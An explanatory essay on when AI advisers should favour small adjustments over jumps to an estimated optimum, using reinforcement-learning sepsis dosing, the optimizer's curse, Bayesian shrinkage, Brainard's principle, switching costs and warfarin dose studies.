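# When AI should recommend a small change to an ongoing course of action rather than a jump to its estimated optimum

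## What it means to change a course already under way

Many AI systems give advice on something already under way, such as a course of treatment, a half-written piece of software or a delivery round. The current plan is whatever people are doing when the advice arrives, and the estimated optimum is the option the model rates highest. These can be very different. The system can recommend going straight to the estimated optimum, taking a smaller step towards it, or changing nothing for now. The best choice depends on how reliable the rating is, the drawbacks of making the change, and what happens to someone who stays on the current plan. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a model's recommendations with the treatment patients were already receiving.

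### From no drug to 0.786

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. In its severe form, septic shock, the blood vessels widen and blood pressure falls. Doctors give fluids and often a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the vessels to raise blood pressure. Suppose a patient is receiving no vasopressor, and at the next decision a model recommends norepinephrine, the usual first choice, at 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min). In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) trained a model on American intensive-care records and found that it made recommendations like this. Clinicians in the same records sometimes made the same change, but far less often.

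The number is oddly precise because the model could choose only between no vasopressor and four dose bands, with medians of 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. The top band runs from 0.45 to 1.005, so the recommendation amounts to "somewhere in the top band", and the model could not recommend 0.5 rather than 1.0.

Even the bottom of that band is a large dose for a patient who has had no norepinephrine. Trials generally start the drug at about 0.05 to 0.1 and adjust from there (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, 2026), so 0.786 is roughly eight to sixteen times an ordinary first dose. An expert panel made needing more than 0.5 one criterion for refractory septic shock, among the gravest forms of the condition (European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, *Clinical criteria for the definition of refractory septic shock*,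 2026). The drug also acts fast, with a half-life of seconds or minutes. Jia and colleagues warn that raising the dose rapidly can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm, and that lowering it rapidly can cause a sudden fall in pressure.

Following the recommendation anyway would be justified only if the patient were ill enough for a lower dose to fail, the model's estimate for the top band rested on enough similar patients, and the delay were more dangerous than the sudden rise. A low dose could plausibly fail, since Hiroto and colleagues report that starting doses of 0.025 or 0.05 appeared too small to bring severely hypotensive patients to their target pressure within an hour. But they take this as a reason to start at about 0.1 or higher in selected patients, which is still far below 0.786. They also cite evidence that the pressure response weakens as the dose rises, markedly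 so from about 0.3 upward, so the last part of the jump may add little pressure.

Moving part of the way would mean starting near 0.1 mcg/kg/min and watching the patient's blood pressure. NDCList's *Norepinephrine Bitartrate Injection, Solution*, a copy of the US drug label, gives an initial dose of 8 to 12 micrograms per minute, with a blood pressure check every two minutes until the pressure is right. For an 80 kg patient, that is 0.1 to 0.15 mcg/kg/min. The model's advice would come to about 63 micrograms per minute for the same patient. Ten minutes at the lower rate yields five readings, which are evidence about this patient that the model did not have when it made its recommendation.

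There is also a case for waiting to start a vasopressor. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor if the low blood pressure persists, though the evidence is of very low certainty. They allow for starting both at once, case by case, in unstable shock, whose signs include mottled skin and an altered mental state. Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, reviewed eleven studies comparing earlier and later starts. The two randomised trials found no difference in their main outcomes, and the observational studies had conflicting results. Waiting therefore looks defensible when a patient's blood pressure is rising with fluid alone, but it is much harder to defend when the patient has mottled skin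 and an altered mental state.

### How reinforcement learning describes the case

The model in this example came from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system to maximize its total reward over a sequence of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the standard vocabulary, which fits the sepsis case well.

The state describes the situation at the moment of decision. Jia and colleagues used 47 features of the patient, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The action is what the system can choose, here one of 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses. A policy is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action.

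The reward is a number that scores what follows an action. The method that Jia and colleagues adapted gave +15 at the end for a patient who survived and −15 for one who died, and smaller amounts along the way for changes in organ failure and blood lactate. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, examine a later model for septic shock that lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 whenever the norepinephrine dose came down. They point out that the small gains can add up to more than the large loss; before any discounting, twenty reductions are enough to offset the penalty for a death. In the sepsis model, the original reward had no penalty for an abrupt change of dose, so training gave the system no reason to avoid one.

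Value is the total reward that a policy can expect from a given state onward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward fifteen steps away counts 86% as much as an immediate one. The value of an action is the same sum for taking that action now and then following the policy. The estimated optimum is the action with the highest estimated value, which in the opening case was the top dose band.

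All this assumes that the state contains everything relevant, so how a patient reached it makes no difference (the Markov assumption). If the state leaves out the current dose, two patients with the same readings get the same advice, even though one is on 0.7 and the other on nothing. Following it is a small change for the first patient and a large one for the second. Murray and colleagues use the term state aliasing for cases where a model fails to distinguish situations that call for different responses.

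The sepsis model learned offline, using only stored records and never trying out doses on patients. The rule that produced those records, here the habits of clinicians, is the baseline policy (Murphy calls it the "behavior policy"). As Murphy explains, an offline learner has no data on the results of actions that nobody took in a given state, and it cannot get that data by trying them.

Off-policy evaluation estimates from the same records how well a new policy would do. Jia and colleagues fitted a model of how patients move from state to state and computed expected rewards from it. Clinicians scored 7.16, the learned policy 10.9, and a modified policy, trained to avoid the largest dose jumps, 8.07. The modified policy appears to give up 2.8 points of benefit, but the estimate is weakest where the new policy differs from the records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who built an earlier and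 well-known sepsis system, used a different technique, which draws on the stretches of treatment where model and clinicians agree. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), they write that little inference is possible where the two differ. A fitted model can produce a number for those stretches only by extrapolating.

Extrapolating to high doses is especially difficult. Hiroto and colleagues cite a study in which only 17% of patients on 1.0 mcg/kg/min or more survived, and caution that such a dose may be a sign of extreme illness rather than a cause of death. A learner has to separate the effect of the dose from that of the illness, using records in which high doses and extreme illness nearly always occur together. The 2.8 points could therefore be a real benefit lost to caution or an error in the estimate, and we cannot tell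 which from the three scores. Murray and colleagues hold that off-policy evaluation is suited to forming hypotheses and cannot replace a prospective test.

### Three distances

Whether a recommendation is a small change depends on the starting point, and people who speak of "staying close" often don't distinguish between three starting points.

The patient's body responds to how far the dose has moved from the last one, here from zero an hour ago to 0.786 now. This is a change over time in one person's treatment, measured in units of dose. Its size also depends on the time interval used. The system that Komorowski and colleagues built works in four-hour steps, so some of the jumps from zero to a top-band dose in clinicians' records could have been a series of small increases at the bedside.

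The distance from the previous version of the policy matters to the people who train the model. Training changes the policy in rounds, and each round can change it slightly or drastically. This doesn't have to involve a patient.

The distance from the baseline policy is how far a policy departs from existing practice. In the records Jia and colleagues studied, clinicians gave a vasopressor 15% of the time. The learned policy would have given one 38% of the time, and the modified policy 24%.

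A policy can be near on one of these measures and far on another. A model that copies clinicians perfectly is at zero distance from the baseline, yet it will jump from no dose to the top dose band in the same patients in whom clinicians did. The modified policy gives vasopressors more often than clinicians do, but its doses change far more smoothly than those of the learned policy it replaced. A frozen policy has no updates from one day to the next, but its advice can still jump when a patient's lactate rises overnight. A policy that starts out random and learns to imitate clinicians goes through an enormous update and ends up exactly at existing practice.

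Limiting one of these distances does not limit the others. For example, capping the size of training updates does not stop the finished policy from recommending 0.786 to a patient who is currently receiving nothing.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Dose changes have natural units. Policies are sets of probabilities and need a different yardstick, and the common one is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a new policy π and a comparison policy b, in one state, it is

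KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / b(a)]

where the sum runs over the possible actions. In words: for each action, take the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes it, then average these using the new policy's own probabilities.

Reduce the sepsis case to two actions, giving a vasopressor or not, and treat the overall shares as if they came from a single state. Clinicians then stand at 15% and 85%, the learned policy at 38% and 62%:

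0.38 × ln(0.38/0.15) + 0.62 × ln(0.62/0.85) = 0.353 − 0.196 ≈ 0.158

For the modified policy, at 24% and 76%, the same sum gives about 0.028. The divergence between identical policies is zero. The learned policy is about two and a half times as far from clinicians as the modified policy in percentage points (23 against 9), but its divergence is nearly six times as large, so the measure increases disproportionately with larger departures. The measure is also asymmetric. With clinicians as the new policy and the learned policy as the comparison, the result is 0.129.

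Averaging can hide differences in which patients each policy treats. If two policies each give vasopressors 15% of the time, but to entirely different patients, their overall shares show no divergence. In practice, researchers therefore compare policies state by state, which gives larger numbers. If a policy always picks an action that clinicians chose 5% of the time in that state, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If clinicians never chose it, the divergence is infinite, which is appropriate because the records contain no example of what happens next.

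The same formula can measure a training update, with the previous version of the policy as the comparison. A policy might start at the clinicians' 15% and raise its use of vasopressors by two percentage points in each of twelve rounds. No single round has a divergence above about 0.0015, but the final policy, at 39%, has a divergence of 0.17 from the starting point, over a hundred times that of any one round. Such gradual drift is reasonable when a system can act and gather fresh data after each round, because the new data comes from the current policy. Murphy notes that offline learning can't gather data this way and needs some other way to limit the gap from the baseline.

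KL divergence doesn't account for the size of a dose. If clinicians used doses of 0.04 and 0.786 equally often, moving a tenth of the probability from "no drug" to either dose changes the divergence by the same amount. KL divergence can measure a training update or a departure from practice, but it can't replace checking what the patient received an hour ago.

### Two opposite errors

A jump to the estimated optimum can harm the patient if the estimate is wrong. Suppose a patient gets a dose of 0.786 because a few unusual records made the highest dose band look good, when 0.1 would have been enough. Hiroto and colleagues describe an observational study of 250 patients with septic shock in which 34% developed disturbed heart rhythms, and the risk rose with the highest dose a patient had received. Turning the pump down clears the drug within minutes but does not restore tissue that has died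 from lack of blood.

The other mistake is to stay with a failing plan. The patient's blood pressure remains low and the model correctly estimates that the patient needs much more support, but the team keeps to the current plan or makes only small increases from a dose too low to work. The medical literature uses the term "treatment inertia" for cases where clinicians fail to start, intensify or reduce a treatment even though the evidence supports doing so.

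A safeguard against the first error can cause the second, and how serious the second becomes depends as much on the time between decisions as on the size of the step. If a rule allows the dose to rise by at most 0.1 at each decision, reaching 0.786 takes eight increases. With a decision every ten minutes, the patient reaches that dose in a little over an hour, after dozens of pressure readings and with a chance to stop at any of them. With a decision every four hours, it takes 28 hours.

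## Why the estimated best option is less reliable the farther it lies from current practice

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest, the winning estimate tends to be too high. This happens even if each estimate is right on average, because picking the highest favours options that were overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. The curse can occur at any distance from the current plan, but it is usually worse farther away, where there is less data and estimates are noisier.

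### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three treatments each have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each one separately, with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the treatment the analyst recommends will on average fall short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations. With ten equally good options, the shortfall is 1.54. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces these figures from the 2006 paper. Each added option increases the shortfall by less than the one before. The same calculation gives about 1.97 for 25 options, the number of dose combinations in the sepsis model of Jia and colleagues.

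Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that doesn't need the options to be equally good. If C is the option with the highest estimate and B is the truly best option, then C's estimate is at least as high as B's, and C's true value is at most B's. So C's overestimate (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and B is the best option whatever the estimates turn out to be. C's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

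The curse is weaker when the options truly differ in value, because the analyst then picks the best one more often. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1 and the errors are as before, the analyst picks correctly 73% of the time and the expected overestimate is 0.54. The 2006 paper reported only 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding a mistake in their simulation. With gaps of 2 between the true values, the corrected overestimate is 0.21 and the original was 0.05, so the curse weakens much more slowly as the gaps grow than the original results suggested.

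Shared errors also reduce the tendency to overestimate the chosen option. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each equally likely to be overrated or underrated by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate has a 75% chance of being too high. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chance is 50% and the average overestimate is zero. This favours small changes, because the estimates for two similar doses draw on similar patients and the same modelling assumptions. Their errors probably overlap a good deal, so the comparison between them can be sound even when both estimates are off.

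Choosing between models has the same problem. As de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) explain in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, if a developer tests several models on one validation set, the winner's apparent performance is biased upward. A hospital could therefore choose a model that scored highest partly by chance, then use it to choose a dose whose estimated benefit is also highest partly by chance.

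### What distance adds

In treatment records the errors are far from equal. Most patients got something close to usual practice, and few got anything very different.

Suppose a treatment's value is the number of patients in 100 who survive, normally about 70. The sampling error of an estimate from n patients is √(70 × 30/n). With 525 patients the error is 2 points, and with 15 patients it is about 12.

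Error also grows with distance from current practice when an analyst fits one model to all the patients. If the model is a straight line of survival against dose, the error in the line's height is smallest at the average dose and larger by a factor of √(1 + k²) at k standard deviations from it. An error of 2 points at the average dose therefore becomes about 12 points six standard deviations away. The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line at every dose. If it bends where there are no patients, the true error is larger than the formula's result.

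If two options are both truly worth 70, but one is estimated with an error of 2 and the other with an error of 12, each gets the higher estimate half the time. That higher estimate is too high by an average of 0.3 points when it belongs to the precise option and 9.4 when it belongs to the noisy one. With five options of each kind, all worth 70, a noisy one has the highest estimate about 93% of the time. So a system that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick options with little data behind them. This is a central difficulty for algorithms that learn from stored records, and one reason a model may abruptly recommend a rare action.

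Distance in dose is only a proxy for a lack of data, and sometimes a poor one. If half the hospitals in a region use a low starting dose and half use a high one, switching between them is a big change, but there is plenty of evidence about both doses. A dose just outside the usual range may have almost no records. Some errors also don't shrink with more records, such as those that arise because high doses and extreme illness occur together in the sepsis data.

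### Shrinking the estimates

The usual remedy is to treat an estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. This pulls the estimate towards the prior expectation, and the pull is stronger for noisier estimates. If the prior has centre m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate V has error σ, the shrunken value is

m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

(This assumes that both the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution.)

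Suppose the prior is centred on 70 with a standard deviation of 5. A model rates a small change at 72, with an error of 2, and a jump at 80, with an error of 12.

Small change: w = 25/(25 + 4) = 0.86, so the value is 70 + 0.86 × 2 ≈ 71.7

Jump: w = 25/(25 + 144) = 0.15, so the value is 70 + 0.15 × 10 ≈ 71.5

The jump had an eight-point lead and now trails slightly, but if the remaining errors are independent, there is still about a 48% chance that it is truly better. With a prior standard deviation of 6, the jump leads the small change by 72.0 to 71.8. The example supports giving almost no weight to an eight-point lead based on the equivalent of 15 patients, but it is only weak evidence that the small change is better.

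Ben-Haim asks where the prior comes from, which is a fair objection because so much depends on it. One answer is a hierarchical model, which estimates the spread of true values from the whole set of options. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and so did a paper that appeared a year later, which its co-author Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) study the same bias in large-scale experiments at Meta. They warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. To reduce this sensitivity, their method adds a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment. It reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and on Meta's data.

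Meta can run many experiments, which makes it easier to learn what a typical effect looks like. A doctor considering a rare treatment for an unusual patient has no comparable record. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing charities to fund, argues that Bayesian remedies are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly. This seems right as a warning against treating the adjusted estimates as precise. But using the raw estimates without a prior amounts to assuming that every value was equally plausible beforehand, which is harder to defend than a rough prior.

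Ben-Haim prefers a method that avoids priors. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value, then picks the option that could fall short of its estimate by the largest multiple of its own error and still meet that minimum. If the minimum is 65, the small change has a margin of (72 − 65)/2 = 3.5 errors and the jump has (80 − 65)/12 = 1.25, so the small change is safer. If the minimum is 75, the small change's estimate is already too low, and only the jump has any margin. The jump has the larger margin whenever the minimum is above 70.4. The small change therefore suits someone who would accept roughly what the current plan delivers, while someone who needs a lot more has to consider the jump despite its larger error.

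### Why shrunken estimates need no bonus for closeness

Favouring the option nearest the current plan after already shrinking the estimates counts the same doubt twice. If the prior and the assumptions about errors are right, the shrunken values are no longer subject to the optimizer's curse, and the option with the highest value is the best choice on the evidence. A jump worth 73 after shrinkage is then better than a small change worth 71.7, unless making the jump has drawbacks that the score leaves out.

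The jump's value remains uncertain by about 4.6 points, and the small change's by only 1.9. This extra uncertainty doesn't make the jump riskier for a single patient if the value is a chance of survival, because a chance that might be 67% or 76%, and averages 71.5%, is a 71.5% chance of surviving. It matters more to a hospital that plans to treat a thousand patients the same way, because one wrong estimate would affect all of them.

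Many systems show a recommendation without estimating its error, and a clinician can't properly shrink an estimate without knowing how noisy it is. Distance from usual practice is then a rough guide to the size of the error, so some preference for nearby options is reasonable. If a system reports properly shrunken values, this reason for preferring nearby options no longer applies.

### Brainard's reason for doing less

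Shrinkage helps with choosing between options. In 1967, the economist William Brainard asked how far to move economic policy when the effect of moving is uncertain. Powell (2018), in *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, a speech he gave as chair of the US Federal Reserve, compared caution under this uncertainty to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength is unknown.

The derivation is short, and Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets it out in full. Suppose that without a drug a patient's blood pressure would be 10 points below target. Each unit of the drug raises it by k points, where k has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After a units the remaining gap is 10 − ka. Assume that overshooting is as bad as undershooting and that harm grows with the square of the miss. The expected squared miss is

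E[(10 − ka)²] = (10 − a)² + 0.25a²

The first term is the average miss, squared. The second is the variance that comes from the drug's uncertain effect, and it grows with the dose. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−2(10 − a) + 0.5a = 0, so a = 8

A dose of 10 hits the target on average but has an expected squared miss of 25, all from variance. A dose of 8 falls 2 points short on average but has an expected squared miss of 20, with 4 from the shortfall and 16 from variance. Uncertainty that doesn't depend on the dose, such as random swings in pressure, adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect the choice.

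Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, writes the result as a fraction of the full response, 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the effect divided by its mean. Here v is 0.5 and the fraction is 80%. At v = 0.2 it is 96%, so moderate uncertainty hardly changes the response. The fraction falls to half only at v = 1, where the standard deviation is as large as the mean effect. The argument therefore supports stopping somewhat short of the estimated optimum, and seldom supports a tiny step.

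### The starting point for caution

The 8 units in this example are measured from zero, where the drug has no effect and so adds no uncertainty, not from the patient's current dose. Martin makes the equivalent point that a cautious policy-maker keeps interest rates nearer the neutral rate, which may be some distance from the current rate.

This can make the cautious change the larger one. Suppose the patient is already on 12 units and the drug's effect varies independently from hour to hour. The best dose is 10 units if we ignore the uncertainty and 8 if we allow for it, so caution increases the cut from 2 units to 4. In this case, Brainard's argument supports moving further from 12 rather than staying near it.

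The current plan becomes the right starting point when the patient's response to the present dose is known and steady and only the effect of a further change is uncertain, because leaving the dose alone then adds no uncertainty. If the pressure is still 10 points low and each extra unit has the same uncertain effect as before, the rule gives an increase of 8 units. These assumptions fit a patient who has been stable on one dose for hours much better than one whose condition is changing.

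Even then, a smaller first step may not reduce the total response. In Martin's basic model, each decision offsets a constant fraction of the remaining problem. If that fraction is 80%, a gap of 10 shrinks to 2 on average after the first decision and to 0.4 after the second. When the original disturbance would never fade by itself, the total response is the same as if it were made all at once, but spread over time. The total is smaller only if the disturbance would have faded.

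### When uncertainty calls for a stronger move

Brainard knew that the principle had exceptions. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (Shuetrim and Thompson, 1999) reports that Alan Blinder, who popularized it among central bankers, called it extremely wise but admitted that it isn't robust.

The best-known exception concerns how long a problem will last. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that a central bank may do better to respond more strongly when it is unsure how persistent inflation is, though uncertainty about other parameters dampens the response. Barlevy explains the asymmetry with a simpler model. If a policy-maker reacts too little to a lasting disturbance, the error persists, while the error from reacting too strongly to a brief one soon fades. Reacting too little is therefore the worse mistake, which favours a stronger response.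 *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces the finding to work by Roger Craine in 1979 and lists several later confirmations. Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, apply similar reasoning to the euro area and favour larger early rate rises. The clinical parallel would be a fall in blood pressure that may or may not continue.

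Correlated uncertainties can also reverse the result. Martin considers a case where the instrument works best when the problem lasts longest, so a strong response insures against a long-lasting problem. The studies Martin surveys give mixed evidence on whether this happens in practice. Those for the United States and Britain gave little or no support for a stronger response, while Shuetrim and Thompson's work on Australia supported one.

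Robust control ignores probabilities and picks the action with the least bad worst case. Barlevy shows that whether it favors bold action, as people often assume, depends on the range of possibilities. In the drug example, if the effect per unit could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the robust dose is the full 10 units, because the worst miss is then 5 points in either direction and any other dose makes one side worse. If the range is 0.2 to 1.2, so that the effect could fall further below the estimate than above it, the robust dose rises to about 14. If the drug might even lower the pressure, the robust dose is zero. As the bottom of the range moves from just above zero to just below it, the dose drops from nearly 17 units to nothing. Robust control can therefore also recommend an abrupt change for a trivial gain in the worst case.

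Powell names two further situations where doing too little does more harm than doing too much: when a severe event such as a financial crisis threatens, and when the public may lose confidence that inflation will return to target. On the second, economists at the Banque de France show that if firms expect a timid response, they raise prices further, which makes the original problem worse. Expectations play no such role in a blood vessel's response to norepinephrine, but a patient can face the threat of a severe event. Close to cardiac arrest, harm doesn't grow equally on both sides of the target, so the calculation behind Brainard's 8 units would not apply.

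### When closeness is a good guide

The statistical argument favours a small change only if errors grow faster with distance from current practice than the real differences between options do. The shrinkage example used the same prior spread for both options, which is questionable because a slight adjustment can rarely help or harm as much as a drastic one. If the prior standard deviations instead equal the errors, at 2 for the small change and 12 for the jump, both estimates shrink halfway to the prior mean, to 71 and 75, and the jump is clearly better.

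There are two common reasons to doubt that conclusion. A treatment's benefit may level off, as the pressure response to norepinephrine does at higher doses, so the possible gain stops growing while the data become sparser. And if clinicians have long avoided the distant option, they may have had good reasons that the records don't show. If we centre the jump's prior on 60 and keep the spread at 12, the jump's value falls to 70 and the small change is ahead again.

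The value of the current plan also has to be well known for nearby options to be predictable. Data from hundreds of similar patients and several hours of this patient's own response can provide that knowledge. If the plan began an hour ago as a guess, its value isn't well known, and staying close to it has no statistical advantage. Knowing the plan's value doesn't favor a small change if that value is low. Suppose the current plan is known to be worth only 40, and the estimate for a small change shrinks from 42 to 41.7. The plan's failure may be a bad sign for this patient under any treatment, so we lower the jump's prior from 70 to 55 and keep its spread at 5. With an estimate of 80 and an error of 12, the jump is still worth about 58.7.

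## What a change costs, and when to reconsider a plan

Even when a model's estimate is exactly right, the disruption of moving to the better option can outweigh the gain. A new delivery route means phoning customers, and a coding agent that switches to a better design halfway has to discard working code. Whether several small steps or one large change is less disruptive depends on how the disruption varies with the size of the change.

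### How the cost grows with the step

Suppose the current plan is 10 units from the estimated optimum. If a step costs the square of its size, moving all 10 units at once costs 10² = 100, while five steps of 2 cost 5 × 2² = 20. If every step instead costs 5, whatever its size, the jump costs 5 and the five steps cost 25.

| Equal steps | Cost if each step costs its square | Cost if each step costs 5 | Cost if both apply |
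|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Drug changes often have both kinds of cost. The body usually tolerates several small changes better than one abrupt change, but each change, however small, takes staff time and may need a follow-up test. With the numbers in the table, four or five steps have the lowest total cost.

### Partial adjustment

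If the only penalty were the square of each step's size, smaller steps would always be better, because closing a gap of 10 in n equal steps gives a total penalty of 100/n. A penalty for spending longer away from the optimum limits how small the steps should be. Suppose this penalty is half the square of the gap that remains after each decision. Five equal steps leave gaps of 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, which add 60 to the 20 for the steps themselves, for a total of 80. A single jump leaves no gap, so its total is still 100.

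The best schedule does better than either. After each decision the problem is the same as before but smaller, so the best rule leaves the same fraction r of the gap every time. Starting from a gap g, the total cost is

g² × [(1 − r)² + ½r²] / (1 − r²)

The total cost is lowest at r = ½, when each move closes half the remaining gap. Starting 10 units away, the plan moves 5 units, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, for a total cost of 50. Economists call this partial adjustment. The best fraction depends on the cost of the remaining gap. If that cost is 3.2 times the square of the gap instead of half the square, the best first move is 8 units.

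Brainard's argument about uncertain effects also leads to closing a fixed fraction of a gap, but it measures that gap from the point where the drug has no effect. Here the cost comes from moving, so the gap should be measured from the current plan. Partial adjustment therefore directly supports a small change, even if the model has no uncertainty.

### A band with no changes

The rule is different when a change has a fixed cost. If the waiting cost is still half the squared gap per decision and ten decisions remain, leaving a gap g alone costs 5g² in total. If a change of any size costs 5, the best advice is to do nothing unless the gap is larger than 1. When it is larger, the best advice is to close it completely, because a half-move also costs 5 and leaves part of the gap open.

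The band widens as the task nears its end, so a recommendation that was worth following early on can later be a waste of effort. With two decisions left, leaving the gap alone loses only g², and a change is worthwhile only if the gap is above √5, about 2.2.

If the optimum itself wanders at random, a correction may soon be out of date. Treat the wandering as continuous, with variance σ² per decision, and suppose that the plan returns to the optimum whenever the gap reaches h. Changes then occur every h²/σ² decisions on average, and the average cost per decision is

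5σ²/h² + h²/12

The first term is the cost of changing and the second is the cost of the gap. Their total is lowest when h⁴ = 60σ², which gives a band of about 2.8 on either side for σ = 1. Because h is raised to the fourth power, even a small cost of changing justifies a fairly wide band. Reducing that cost from 5 to 0.5 narrows the band only to about 1.6 on either side.

When the cost of a change is proportional to the distance moved, splitting the move into steps doesn't change the total cost. There is still a band around the optimum where moving isn't worthwhile, but the best move from outside it is to the nearest edge. With ten decisions left and a cost of 5 per unit, the plan should stop half a unit short of the optimum, because moving the last half-unit would cost more than it saves.

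A system that leaves the costs of switching out of its ratings will recommend a switch whenever another option's estimate becomes even slightly higher than the current one's, and will recommend switching back when the order reverses.

### Correcting for chance

A second reason to leave a plan alone, even when changing it takes no money or effort, is that correcting for random variation can make results worse. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for work on industrial quality, illustrated this with a funnel experiment. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops marbles through a funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to get them to stop as close as possible to a target. With the funnel fixed above the target, the marbles scatter around it. The natural response is to correct each miss by moving the funnel 3 cm to the right, for example, if a marble stops 3 cm to the left.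 Advantive's *Statistical Process Control 101* lists this as the "human nature" approach and notes that it doubles the variation.

If the funnel is at position f relative to the target and the drop has a chance error e₁, the marble lands at f + e₁. Moving the funnel by −(f + e₁) puts it at −e₁, so the next marble lands at e₂ − e₁. The two errors are independent and each has variance σ², so the variance doubles from σ² to 2σ², and the typical miss grows by about 41%.

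Smaller corrections do less damage but still increase the variance. If the person corrects a fraction λ of each miss, the variance settles at 2σ²/(2 − λ). Correcting half gives 1.33σ², and correcting a fifth gives 1.11σ². It is best to make no correction, which keeps the variance at σ², because each miss was pure chance and contains no information about where the funnel should be. Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* uses Deming's word "tampering" for harmful changes made in reaction to chance events.

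All this depends on the process being stable. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that situations where active control increases the variance are uncommon in the continuous process industries, which have used such control with excellent results for decades. The funnel model shows how correction helps when the process drifts. Suppose someone keeps nudging the table, so that the aim drifts at random by an amount with variance 0.5 between drops, while the chance error of each drop has variance 1. If nobody corrects the funnel, the variance of the misses grows without limit. Correcting every miss in full keeps it at 2.5. Correcting half of each miss keeps it at 2, the lowest possible, because each miss is now partly chance and partly drift.

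An adviser needs to know whether what it monitors is stable or drifting. Factories use control charts for this. A common rule is to act only when a reading falls more than three standard deviations from the mean, which happens in about three of every thousand readings when the process is stable. This rule also sets a no-change band, but the band's width depends on the noise in the readings rather than the cost of a change.

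### A single odd blood test

Dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is a medical example of the problem. Doctors monitor the drug's effect with the international normalized ratio (INR), which measures how slowly the blood clots. The usual target range is 2.0 to 3.0. The risk of clots rises below that range, and the risk of bleeding rises above it. Even patients who have done well on one dose for months occasionally have a reading outside the range.

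Schulman, Melinyshyn and colleagues (2010), in *Single-dose adjustment versus no adjustment of warfarin in stably anticoagulated patients*, tested whether to adjust a dose in response to an out-of-range INR. They randomised 160 patients who had taken the same dose for at least three months and then had an out-of-range INR between 1.5 and 4.4, with either no explanation or a temporary, removable cause. According to the trial's registry record on MedPath, one group took a single larger dose if the reading was low and skipped or reduced one dose if it was high. The other group changed nothing. Two weeks later, 48 patients (60%) in the adjustment group were back in range, compared with 45 (56%) in the other group (odds ratio 1.17, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 2.30).

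More than half the readings therefore returned to range without a dose change, as expected if many of them were due to chance. But the interval is wide. If 56% is the true figure without adjustment, the figure with adjustment could be anywhere from about 43% to 75%, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit from adjustment. It also measured the INR rather than bleeding or clots. Schulman and colleagues conclude that it seems reasonable to keep the dose and repeat the test in about two weeks.

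The trial can't show the harm that Deming's experiment predicts, which would come from changing the regular dose after each odd reading. Both groups went back to their old dose after one day, and the effect of a single altered dose has largely worn off after two weeks. In *Warfarin dose reduction vs watchful waiting for mild elevations*, Banet, Waterman and colleagues looked at dose reductions after a slightly high INR. The median follow-up INR was back in the target range, at 2.7, in the 148 patients who kept their dose, and was 2.5 in the 77 who cut it by up to 20%. In the six who cut it by more than 20%, it was 1.7, below the range. Six patients are very few, and the size of the cut wasn't randomized, but the results fit Deming's prediction.

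*Warfarin dose management affects INR control* estimates how wide the band should be. In this observational study, which followed patients for an average of 15 months, clinicians typically changed the dose at an INR of 1.8 or lower, or 3.2 or higher, and patients spent 68% of the time in range. A statistical model predicted 74% if clinicians had waited for 1.7 or 3.3. Patients whose number of dose changes was close to what the model predicted were in range 70.1% of the time, compared with 65.8% for those with fewer changes and 62.0% for those with more. Unstable patients need more changes, so their instability may explain part of the last figure. A randomised trial would have to confirm the predicted gain from widening the band.

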